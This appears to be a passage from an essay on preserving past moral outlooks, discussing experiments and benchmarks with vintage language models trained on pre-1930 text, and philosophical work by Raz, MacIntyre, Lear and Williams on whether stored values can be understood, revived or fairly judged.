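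Participants first rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then learned which model they had, asked it some questions and tried to predict its moral judgements. One item, adapted from a 1936 Gallup poll, concerned a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Participants had to guess whether the model would call this good, bad or neither, and why. Each person did four of the twelve items, with up to three attempts at each and a score after every attempt. They then talked with the model again and repeated the ratings.

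| Rating of how much people valued being good | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago, talkie group | 5.49 | 4.66 |
| People 100 years ago, GPT-5.5 group | 5.54 | 5.39 |

Ratings of people today hardly moved in either group. The gap between past and present therefore shifted by 0.79 points more in the talkie group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15; $d = 0.56$, a medium-sized effect). The share of that group who said that people value morality less now than a century ago fell from 61% before the conversation to 41% afterwards. In the GPT-5.5 group it fell from 54% to 50%. People who predicted talkie's answers well did not change their minds more than others. The talkie group was also not reliably more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say that the conversation had made them reconsider their own values.

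The choice of topics may explain part of this result. The twelve items included contraception, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and whether a school should employ an openly gay teacher, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of them. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who had just read talkie's objection to interracial marriage may have lowered their opinion of the period in general, including its kindness. They could test this by repeating the study with items about promises, gifts to beggars or the care of elderly parents, on which the past may compare better.

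The paper lists other limits. The models differed in size, style and ability as well as in cut-off date, and participants knew that talkie was a historical model, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the cut-off. Talkie's makers also trained a model of the same design on modern web text, which would allow a fairer comparison. Participants gave their second ratings only minutes after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

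It is also unclear whether participants ended up closer to the truth. Yakura and colleagues call the belief in moral decline an illusion because people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable in repeated surveys. But opinion polling hardly existed before 1935, so no survey shows how kind people thought one another in 1926. When the researchers compared talkie's answers with the oldest polls they could find, its answers matched the majority view on five of eight items, and random guessing would match at least five about 36% of the time.

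### How well models represent past viewpoints

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote a much larger test, with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. They left out famous authors, whose work modern models might have memorised, and looked for less familiar writers, such as a formerly enslaved man and authors published in Bombay and Peking.

Many of the questions ask for the view of a particular person or group, not just of a period. One asks how the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have judged, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to the rise of Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's memorandum. A British government report of 1882 credited Macaulay. A model that combined the two into a single "colonial-era view" would misrepresent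 both.

Underwood and colleagues first scored the models by comparing the probability each gave to the authentic answer with the probabilities it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. The version of talkie not yet trained for conversation did best. On fill-in-the-blank questions it favoured the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its twin trained on the modern web. Some of this advantage comes from style, since a model trained on web pages gives period prose a low probability.

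They then had the models write their own answers. When a question called for a passage from a given viewpoint, an AI judge compared the answer with authentic passages and flawed ones, and scored it on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

| | Writing from a given viewpoint | Knowledge and inference | Average error in apparent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 years |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 years |
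| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 years |

The most convincing imitations of the past came from models trained on modern text. In checks with human readers, when one model scored 10 points higher than another on the viewpoint scale, readers preferred its answer about 55% of the time. If that holds for larger gaps, readers would prefer GPT-6 Astra's answers to talkie's about 69% of the time. The modern models also use the viewpoint they are given. When the researchers attached the wrong viewpoints to the questions, GPT-5.4's score on this kind of writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

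Vintage models may still be needed, because the mistakes that modern models still make are a serious problem for a reserve. Underwood and colleagues found that modern models exaggerate the differences between old prose and present norms. When they imitate nineteenth-century novels, the characters say "thee" and "thou" when they should not, and the women are too pious. A researcher who used such a model to measure how much morals have changed would therefore tend to overestimate the change. A vintage model should be less prone to this error because it contains little of the present to contrast with the past, but talkie writes too poorly to be a good substitute.

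The modern models may overcome this weakness. Underwood and colleagues tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Shown their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time. It is less clear who could confirm that the weakness was gone. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) asked two humanities scholars to tell real Victorian excerpts from passages by a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875. Each scholar mistook about 40% of the real excerpts for machine writing.

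### Whose views the model gives

A vintage model's answers to new questions can be hard to interpret. When asked about a computer, Grigorian and Yaghoobian's model described it as a "hypertrophied lung". Grigorian and Yaghoobian regard such answers as clues to how Victorians connected ideas. Some may be, but a small model also produces a lot of nonsense, and no one from 1875 is alive to judge whether this answer reflects Victorian thinking.

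Talkie's answers also do not consistently reflect the year 1930. The history newsletter Res Obscura asked 100 copies of talkie "what year is it?" and got a median answer of about 1860 (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*). One copy named Buchanan as the current president and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. When the newsletter asked 70 copies who they were, most described themselves as men, often Londoners, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "gentleman". The newsletter's author, a historian who advised the project, suspects that the etiquette manuals made talkie's conversation more like that of a Victorian parlour.

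Those answers reflect who wrote and whose writing survived. In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's texts, male pronouns outnumber female ones by five to one. Suppose a share $p_i$ of the population holds outlook $i$, and that each holder leaves an average of $w_i$ pages that reach the archive. The outlook's share of the archive is then

$$\frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}.$$

If 5% of people hold an outlook and each leaves 100 times as many pages as a person who doesn't, their pages make up 84% of the text. A developer who knew how many pages each group left per person could correct for this by giving some texts more weight in training, but no weighting can recover the outlook of people who left no text.

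A vintage model also separates opinions that the writers in its training data held together. If half the writers of some period wanted both strict divorce laws and a ban on alcohol, and the other half wanted neither, a model trained on them might support each policy half the time. A researcher who asked about each policy in a separate conversation and then paired the answers would find all four combinations equally often, so the effective number of outlooks would be 4, although the writers had only 2.

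Picking the most common answer has the opposite effect. Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 answers from talkie for each item and showed participants one, usually from the side with the most answers. On euthanasia and the spanking of children, talkie's answers fell on both sides, but each participant who got those items saw only one answer. A museum that let visitors talk to "the voice of 1930" would mislead them in the same way. It would do better to show several conflicting answers, or to specify the kind of person whose view it wanted, as in Chronologic.

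Developers could also train a separate model on each group's records. Res Obscura suggests training a version of talkie to converse using the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where clerks took down the words of accused thieves and their neighbours. It also proposes debates among simulated French peasants, artisans and priests, based on eighteenth-century wills, account books and parish records. Both projects would widen the range of voices, though people on trial had good reason to say what the court wanted to hear.

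A wider range of voices would include prejudiced ones. AI companies train their models to avoid racist statements, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that training a historical model the same way would make it useless for studying racism and empire. Their argument seems right for a research tool. A museum or school would need to give more context, because a model, unlike a page in a display case, can keep generating arguments for a prejudice.

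Finally, talkie has no stake in its answers. Participants often challenged contradictions in them, such as those between statements supporting equality in general and judgments of particular groups. A person might have felt ashamed, lost their temper or changed their mind, and would have had to go on living among people who had heard the answer. The objections had no effect on talkie's conversation with the next participant.

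### Survey archives

Survey archives include many people who would never publish anything, because researchers choose whom to interview. The General Social Survey has interviewed random samples of American adults since 1972. It also keeps each person's answers together, so an analyst can see whether the people who oppose divorce also oppose alcohol. Older polls are less reliable. Gallup's polls in the 1930s, which were meant to mirror the voting public, included too few women, Black Americans and poor people.

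Nobody can add questions to an old survey, and many of its questions may not suit a later purpose. Yakura and colleagues began with more than 450 survey questions on moral subjects and kept only 41 after screening. Many of the rest asked whether some behaviour had become more common, or concerned a fact or an event after 1930.

Surveys also tend to record people's opinions without their reasons, which leaves the same uncertainty as with past attitudes to divorce. In 1936 about four in five Americans told Gallup they disapproved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Some may have thought wives belonged at home, and others that no family should have two jobs while millions were out of work. Newspapers and letters from 1936 contain both arguments, and researchers could at least use a vintage model trained on them to get ideas about what other reasons to look for.

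A survey designed as part of a reserve could combine these strengths. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, for two hours each, and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Curators could do the same with people whose outlook is disappearing, ask about both their judgments and their reasons, and withhold some answers to test the model. Yakura and colleagues suggest a similar check, training a model on one person's writings up to some date and comparing its output with what that person wrote later.

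Because the model in Park's study was modern, it probably filled the gaps in each transcript with what people today usually think. Those guesses would often be right for typical Americans, but they would be least accurate for members of small sects whose views are unlike anyone else's, the people a reserve would most want to interview.

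## Whether a stored value can be brought back

Suppose the last members of a small sect gave long interviews before they died, and archivists kept the recordings safe for two hundred years. For anyone to use the recordings then, something of the sect's values must still exist, and people must be able to understand it, live by it if they choose, and judge whether they should. Archivists can do a lot to preserve the values and make them understandable, but very little to help later people live by them or judge whether to do so.

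### What remains when a practice ends

A value may outlast the last person who holds it, in which case an archive would contain more than a description of something gone. In *The Practice of Value*, the philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) holds that some values exist "only if there are (or were) social practices sustaining them", a condition that a past practice can meet. Nobody could conduct an opera well before there were operas, and Raz finds it hard to believe that Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a kind of excellence that had always been there.

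The words "or were" matter most for a reserve because they mean that the value needs a practice to come into being, but not to continue existing. The practices that sustained Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, yet in Raz's view its forms of excellence still exist. People can know such values from records alone, or forget them and rediscover them.

In this sense, a practice sustains a value when people act roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and openly believe that what they do is worthwhile. They don't have to understand the value well. Members of the sect might have kept a weekly fast for a muddled reason and still sustained a kind of solidarity that none of them mentioned. Interviewers should therefore record what people did and how they treated each other, as well as their explanations.

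Some goods need no practice to exist. Raz lists the pleasures of the senses, the beauty of sunsets, the worth of people, and many moral goods such as freedom, since people can be free without anyone realising it. But he argues that the goods that give a life its meaning depend on practices, directly or indirectly. He says that being a doctor can help make a life meaningful, but being a non-murderer cannot. A reserve would therefore matter more for professions, arts and forms of friendship than for the basic rules of decency.

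For Raz, something is a value only if it really is good, however people treat it. Duelling flourished under its code but may have sustained nothing worthwhile. If a value is instead whatever people treat as worth honouring, it lapses when they stop honouring it. The duelling code would still survive as a standard that a later reader could use to tell a proper challenge from an improper one.

Raz also says that values have no point without people to appreciate them. The goodness of a fruit is unrealised if nobody enjoys eating it, as is the merit of a novel if nobody ever reads it. A stored value is like the unread novel. Restoration, measurement and recombination all remain possible, because each begins with someone reading what was stored.

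### What later readers can understand

Readers may misunderstand what they find without noticing. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) opens with an imagined example. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters, mobs burn down laboratories, and a new government abolishes science teaching and executes the remaining scientists. Later generations want to revive science, but they have only half-chapters, charred pages and instruments that nobody knows how to use. Children recite what survives of the periodic table, and adults debate relativity and phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They use words like "neutrino" fluently but have lost most of the beliefs that gave those words their meaning, and almost nobody realises it.

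First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* compares the story to Walter Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, in which a monk living after a nuclear war spends years decorating a copy of an engineer's blueprint that he cannot read. MacIntyre thinks people already repeat moral language without understanding it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he believes they use objective-sounding moral words to mask arbitrary choices. If he is right, the people who open a reserve will interpret it with broken moral concepts, and even a perfect record may not show them that their concepts are broken.

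Sometimes people can tell that a revival has failed because it doesn't work in practice. In 1732 the botanist Carl Linnaeus watched Sami people in Lapland play a board game called tablut and wrote down its rules in Latin. An English translation of 1811 contained mistakes in the rules, and people who played by it found that one side won too easily. MacIntyre's would-be scientists would also have noticed a problem as soon as they tried to predict an eclipse. Someone who misunderstands an old idea of honour gets no such sign unless a person who lives by it is there to object.

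But a reserve can keep the context along with the fragments, whereas MacIntyre's survivors had lost nearly everything. MacIntyre also thought past outlooks could be recovered, and he spent the second half of *After Virtue* defending Aristotle's ethics. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes from his *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he says that understanding another tradition means trying to supply "the kind of account which an adherent would give". Curators would be applying that standard if they tested new readers against living followers, as suggested earlier.

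MacIntyre learned from people as well as books. An aunt taught him Scots Gaelic, and he described his early life as divided between a Gaelic culture of storytellers and a modern culture of theories. Raz explains why such teachers are hard to replace. He contrasts John, who knows the bus timetable perfectly and could write down everything he knows about it, with Jane, a good judge of wine. Jane weighs many things at once, and even if she can explain each of her choices, she cannot write a procedure that would let someone else make the next one. Raz thinks that understanding a value is like Jane's knowledge of wine, and that people pass on the unspoken part through personal contact. The sect's recordings would therefore preserve many of its members' verdicts but only some of their ability to judge new cases.

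### The Crow after the buffalo

People can also understand a value perfectly and lose the ability to live by it. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear considers the Crow, a people of the American West who lived by hunting buffalo and fought their neighbours for territory. They gave the highest honour to warriors who "counted coup", for example by planting a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and defending that spot to the death. Charles Taylor explains in The New York Review of Books that nearly everything else in Crow life was connected to war. Children took their names from a famous man's exploits, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge.

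Near the end of the nineteenth century the Crow moved to a reservation, where they could no longer hunt buffalo or go to war. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, told a biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Lear takes Plenty Coups's remark as more than an expression of grief. He compares someone who can't get a buffalo burger because the restaurant has run out with someone in a future without restaurants, where nothing a person does could count as ordering one. The Crow were in the second person's position. A man who planted his coup stick on the reservation could neither succeed nor fail at counting coup, because without war the gesture no longer had a function.

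The older Crow still knew what counting coup had been, but they could no longer use the idea to decide what to do. Outsiders can recover some of that knowledge from records. Lear relied partly on the chief's biography and an anthropologist's reports, and readers of his book can understand why the stick mattered. But he says in the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups really meant, and he asks what the chief might have meant if he was trying to say something true.

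Lear also tells how something of the old value survived. Plenty Coups dreamed that the Crow way of life would end and that his people should be like the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. He did not learn from the dream what a good life would look like afterwards. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, and Metapsychology's *Radical Hope* quotes his description of it as hope for "coming back to life in a form that is not yet intelligible". Plenty Coups led the Crow into farming, sided with the United States against rival tribes, urged young people to go to university, and took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories.

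Taylor describes the courage this took as "thinner" than a warrior's, because it was no longer tied to a particular weapon, enemy or piece of ground. It meant facing a frightening situation clearly and acting without knowing the outcome. The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government, and by the old standard he had a strong case. Lear declines to say whether Sitting Bull or Plenty Coups was right, but Taylor thinks Plenty Coups saw the situation more clearly.

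About a century later, a Crow curator, Nina Sanders, organized an exhibition of Crow art and history at Chicago's Field Museum after a year of arguments over how to do it. At the celebration, a tribal leader told Sanders she had counted coup that day. Lear was there, and believes he saw the concept revived in a form Plenty Coups could not have imagined.

This is good evidence that a community can carry a value across a break in the practice that sustained it. It is weaker evidence that an archive could do the same, because Crow people carried this value themselves. The leader had the standing to say what counts as a coup. A stranger who had read about the Crow would have lacked that standing, so the same words to Sanders would only have been a compliment.

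If courage is thinned to mean facing difficulty steadily, most cultures already have it and nobody needs a reserve to keep it. A reserve could add the details that made Crow courage distinctive, but those are also the hardest to carry into another way of life. Raz, in *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, describes a "speciation of values", in which variant practices gradually modify the general value they came from. On that view, a warrior's courage and a curator's could be related as two species are, without either being a poor copy of the other.

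Misunderstanding does the least harm to recombination. Around 1600, a few Florentine scholars and musicians tried to recover the power of Greek tragedy, which some of them believed the Greeks sang throughout. They were probably wrong, since actors seem to have spoken much of the dialogue, but the attempt helped to produce opera. It failed as a restoration, much as revived languages have come back as hybrids. Misunderstanding harms measurement more than one might expect, because a historian who misreads what people meant by "honour" will misjudge how much morals have changed and may never discover the mistake.

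### Whether anyone could live by it

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, distinguishes real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. In a real confrontation, each outlook is a real option for some group of people, meaning that they either hold it already or could adopt it and live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. In a notional confrontation, people know about two outlooks, but at least one of them is not a real option. Williams gives the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai as examples. He thinks enthusiasts could not reproduce such a life even if they copied the armour.

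Chivalric honour is a notional option today. In 1363 Louis of Anjou, a hostage for the ransom of his father, King John II of France, broke his word and escaped from the English. John returned to captivity in London and died there a few months later. He may have had diplomatic reasons too, but people admired him for honouring the agreement. That admiration made sense among nobles who fought in person, held each other to ransom and could ruin a man's name by calling him faithless. A modern soldier cannot join such a society. The American military's code of conduct requires prisoners to refuse parole, so a soldier who gave the enemy his word in return for release would break the code by making the promise.

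A monastic rule is much easier to bring back. Benedict of Nursia wrote his Rule in Italy in the sixth century, and monks and nuns around the world still follow it. A monastery can supply most of what people need to live by its values, including companions, an abbot, a timetable of prayer and an agreement to own nothing individually. The surrounding society has to leave the monks alone, and perhaps buy what they produce, but it doesn't have to share their outlook.

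People have restarted Benedictine monastic life where it had stopped. The French Revolution closed France's monasteries. In 1833 Prosper Guéranger, a priest who had never been a monk, moved into the empty priory of Solesmes with a few companions to live by the Rule of Saint Benedict, and monks still live there today. He did not have to rely on the text alone, because Benedictines had survived elsewhere, and in 1837 he took his vows at one of their abbeys in Rome.

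The revived monasteries differed in some ways from Benedict's. The Rule tells monks to beat disobedient boys and lets parents give a child to the monastery for life, and monks have abandoned both practices. They have also disagreed for centuries about how strictly to follow the rest. Raz would not always conclude that one side is mistaken. When a practice leaves its standard partly open, he thinks rival accounts of that standard can both be right, just as two pianists can play the same Schubert sonata very differently and equally well. A revival can therefore be faithful even if it differs from the original and from other revivals.

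An outlook can also be a real option for some people and notional for their neighbours. Someone who doesn't believe in God could keep the monastic timetable but could hardly share its purpose without self-deception. Circumstances may change what is possible. Williams adds that people may wrongly imagine they could live like samurai, or fail to see what a life open to them has to offer. So a curator can't safely discard every outlook that looks unlivable today.

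Even when a way of life is available, people can't acquire its convictions just by deciding to. Williams argues that a conviction must in some sense come to a person, and that nobody could hold one while knowing that it resulted from a choice, unless the choice itself seemed inescapable. Benedict's procedure for newcomers fits this view well. A novice hears the whole Rule read three times during a trial year and is free to leave, so he lives as a monk for months before he has to commit. A reserve that offered only texts would give people no such trial.

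Williams also thinks there is "no route back from reflectiveness", meaning that people who know that others live differently cannot deliberately make themselves forget it. He has in mind attempts to recreate contented hierarchies, whose members supposedly never questioned their place. Recreating one would require stopping people from asking questions they now know how to ask, and he says the results are often "ludicrous on a small scale and hideous on a larger one". The communities that Shlegeris imagines AI sealing off would have a way to stop the questions, and Williams's warning fully applies to them.

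Restoration is therefore realistic mainly for outlooks that a small group can live by in a society that does not share them. That rules out the duelling code, which only a whole class could enforce. Williams's argument only slightly weakens the case for the other uses. He grants that a samurai's values might inspire thoughts relevant to modern life, and measurement does not require anyone to live by those values.

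### Judging old values by new ones

A breeder who takes old wheat out of a gene bank can test its yield and disease resistance, and storage does not alter those criteria. Breeders' aims change over time, but breeders don't use gene banks to find out whether those aims are right. A reserve of values is meant to check the values people hold when they open it, but they have to judge its contents by those same values.

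Suppose people judge a way of life by how much independence and how much belonging it offers, each scored out of 10. If independence has a weight of $a$, a way of life that scores $x$ for independence and $y$ for belonging is worth

$$a x + (1-a)\,y .$$

Let their present way of life score 8 for independence and 3 for belonging, and let a stored one score 5 and 9.

| Weight on independence | Present way of life | Stored way of life |
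|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

The two are equally good when the weight is two-thirds. If people's weight drifts from 0.6 to 0.9, they come to reject a life they would once have preferred, without making a mistake by their own standards at either time. The volunteers who discussed dilemmas with chatbots shifted briefly in a similar direction. More generally, if people already live in the way their current weights rank highest, nothing in the reserve can rank higher.

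However, few people live that well by their own standards, so a reserve can help them without changing what they care about. For example, a society that prizes health and family life might learn from an old religious tradition that a shared day of rest serves both better than its current arrangements. The society would benefit, but it wouldn't learn whether it prizes the right things.

Raz suggests a fairer way to assess the unfamiliar. He says that people often ask first what kind of thing something is, and then how good it is by the standards of that kind. A Byzantine church and a Gothic one can both be excellent, although the features that make one good would spoil the other. Likewise, a reader should not mark down a monk's life for lacking an independence the monk never sought. But this method can't settle which church to build in a town with room for only one, and some kinds of life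 may be bad even at their best. On such questions, Raz says, we have only argument, with whatever concepts and information we possess. He accepts that gaps in them may cause us to miss some goods and accept some evils.

One reply to this difficulty is that a stored view can surprise people into reconsidering their own. Dante put moneylenders deeper in hell than murderers. A modern reader with a mortgage may be startled that serious people condemned lending at interest so harshly, and may wonder for the first time why it seems harmless now. But surprise alone doesn't show who is mistaken, and many readers will conclude that Dante was. In the Time Machine study, talking to talkie did not reliably make people more likely to say they had reconsidered their own values.

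Depositors could also write down their reasons for holding a value. Medieval critics of usury argued that charging interest means selling time, which belongs to God, and that it lets the rich profit from the needs of the poor. The argument about God gives an atheist little reason to oppose usury, but the one about need may well persuade him. Written reasons therefore depend on readers sharing some premise with the writer, which makes them least effective where values have changed most.

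MacIntyre's theory of traditions suggests how a society might recover a value it no longer accepts. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) explains that a tradition can run into a crisis that another tradition's resources might solve, and that changing over can then be "a movement toward greater intelligibility, not an irrational choice". If a society's own experts could not explain why debt kept ruining its households, and the old critics of usury could, people would have a reason to listen to those critics even without already agreeing with them. But the society has to notice the crisis, and people whose standards have drifted along with their conduct may feel that nothing is wrong.

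Depositors have their own biases. Robin Hanson, who fears that later civilisations will discard what he cares about, wants people to try to save "cherished parts of our culture". One of his readers objected that he would preserve open intellectual inquiry while caring less about liberty and democracy. A collection built this way records what its founders cherished, but later readers may need something the founders thought unimportant.

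People from a living refuge could act as judges or advisers. Benedictines, for example, could tell a town council what owning nothing is like, and correct it when it mistook their poverty for thrift. They would also tend to favour their own way of life, so a fair panel would need both people who had stayed in the monastery and people who had left. The council would still choose the panel and decide how much weight to give it, based on its present values. The refuge's own values may also have drifted, especially if its members consult the same AI systems as everyone else.

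A society could instead commit in advance to consulting the reserve, for example before any major change to its constitution. Williams argues that we should not try to bind future generations to our particular values, but that we have reason to pass on free inquiry and the habit of reflection. A duty only to consult the reserve fits that advice because it leaves later people free to disagree.

Such a duty can ensure that people hear a stored view, but not that they consider it with an open mind. Every year since 1896, a US senator has read George Washington's Farewell Address aloud in the Senate, often to a nearly empty chamber. Washington warned against the spirit of party and against permanent foreign alliances. The Senate has continued the reading through more than a century of party conflict, and it approved the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949. Senators may have had good reasons to depart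 from his advice, but the ceremony does not require them to give any. A stronger rule could require officials to publish a reply to the stored view, but they could still write it as a formality, and a later legislature could repeal the rule.

This objection affects measurement least. Historians can establish that Dante judged moneylending more harshly than most people do now without deciding who was right. Williams thinks words like "good" and "bad" are out of place anyway for outlooks as remote as a samurai's, although he suspects questions of justice may be an exception. Present values still affect which changes seem worth measuring. Recombination is still possible but biased, because people will mostly take the ideas they already half believe.

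Restoration is the most vulnerable, because people have to approve a whole way of life by the standards of the one it would replace. They may still approve it, since few people have only one set of standards. English gentlemen who fought duels were also Christians and subjects of the law, so critics of duelling could appeal to those commitments against the code of honour. Readers of a stored outlook likewise need existing commitments that favour it, and they will have fewer of these if they have all come to value the same things.
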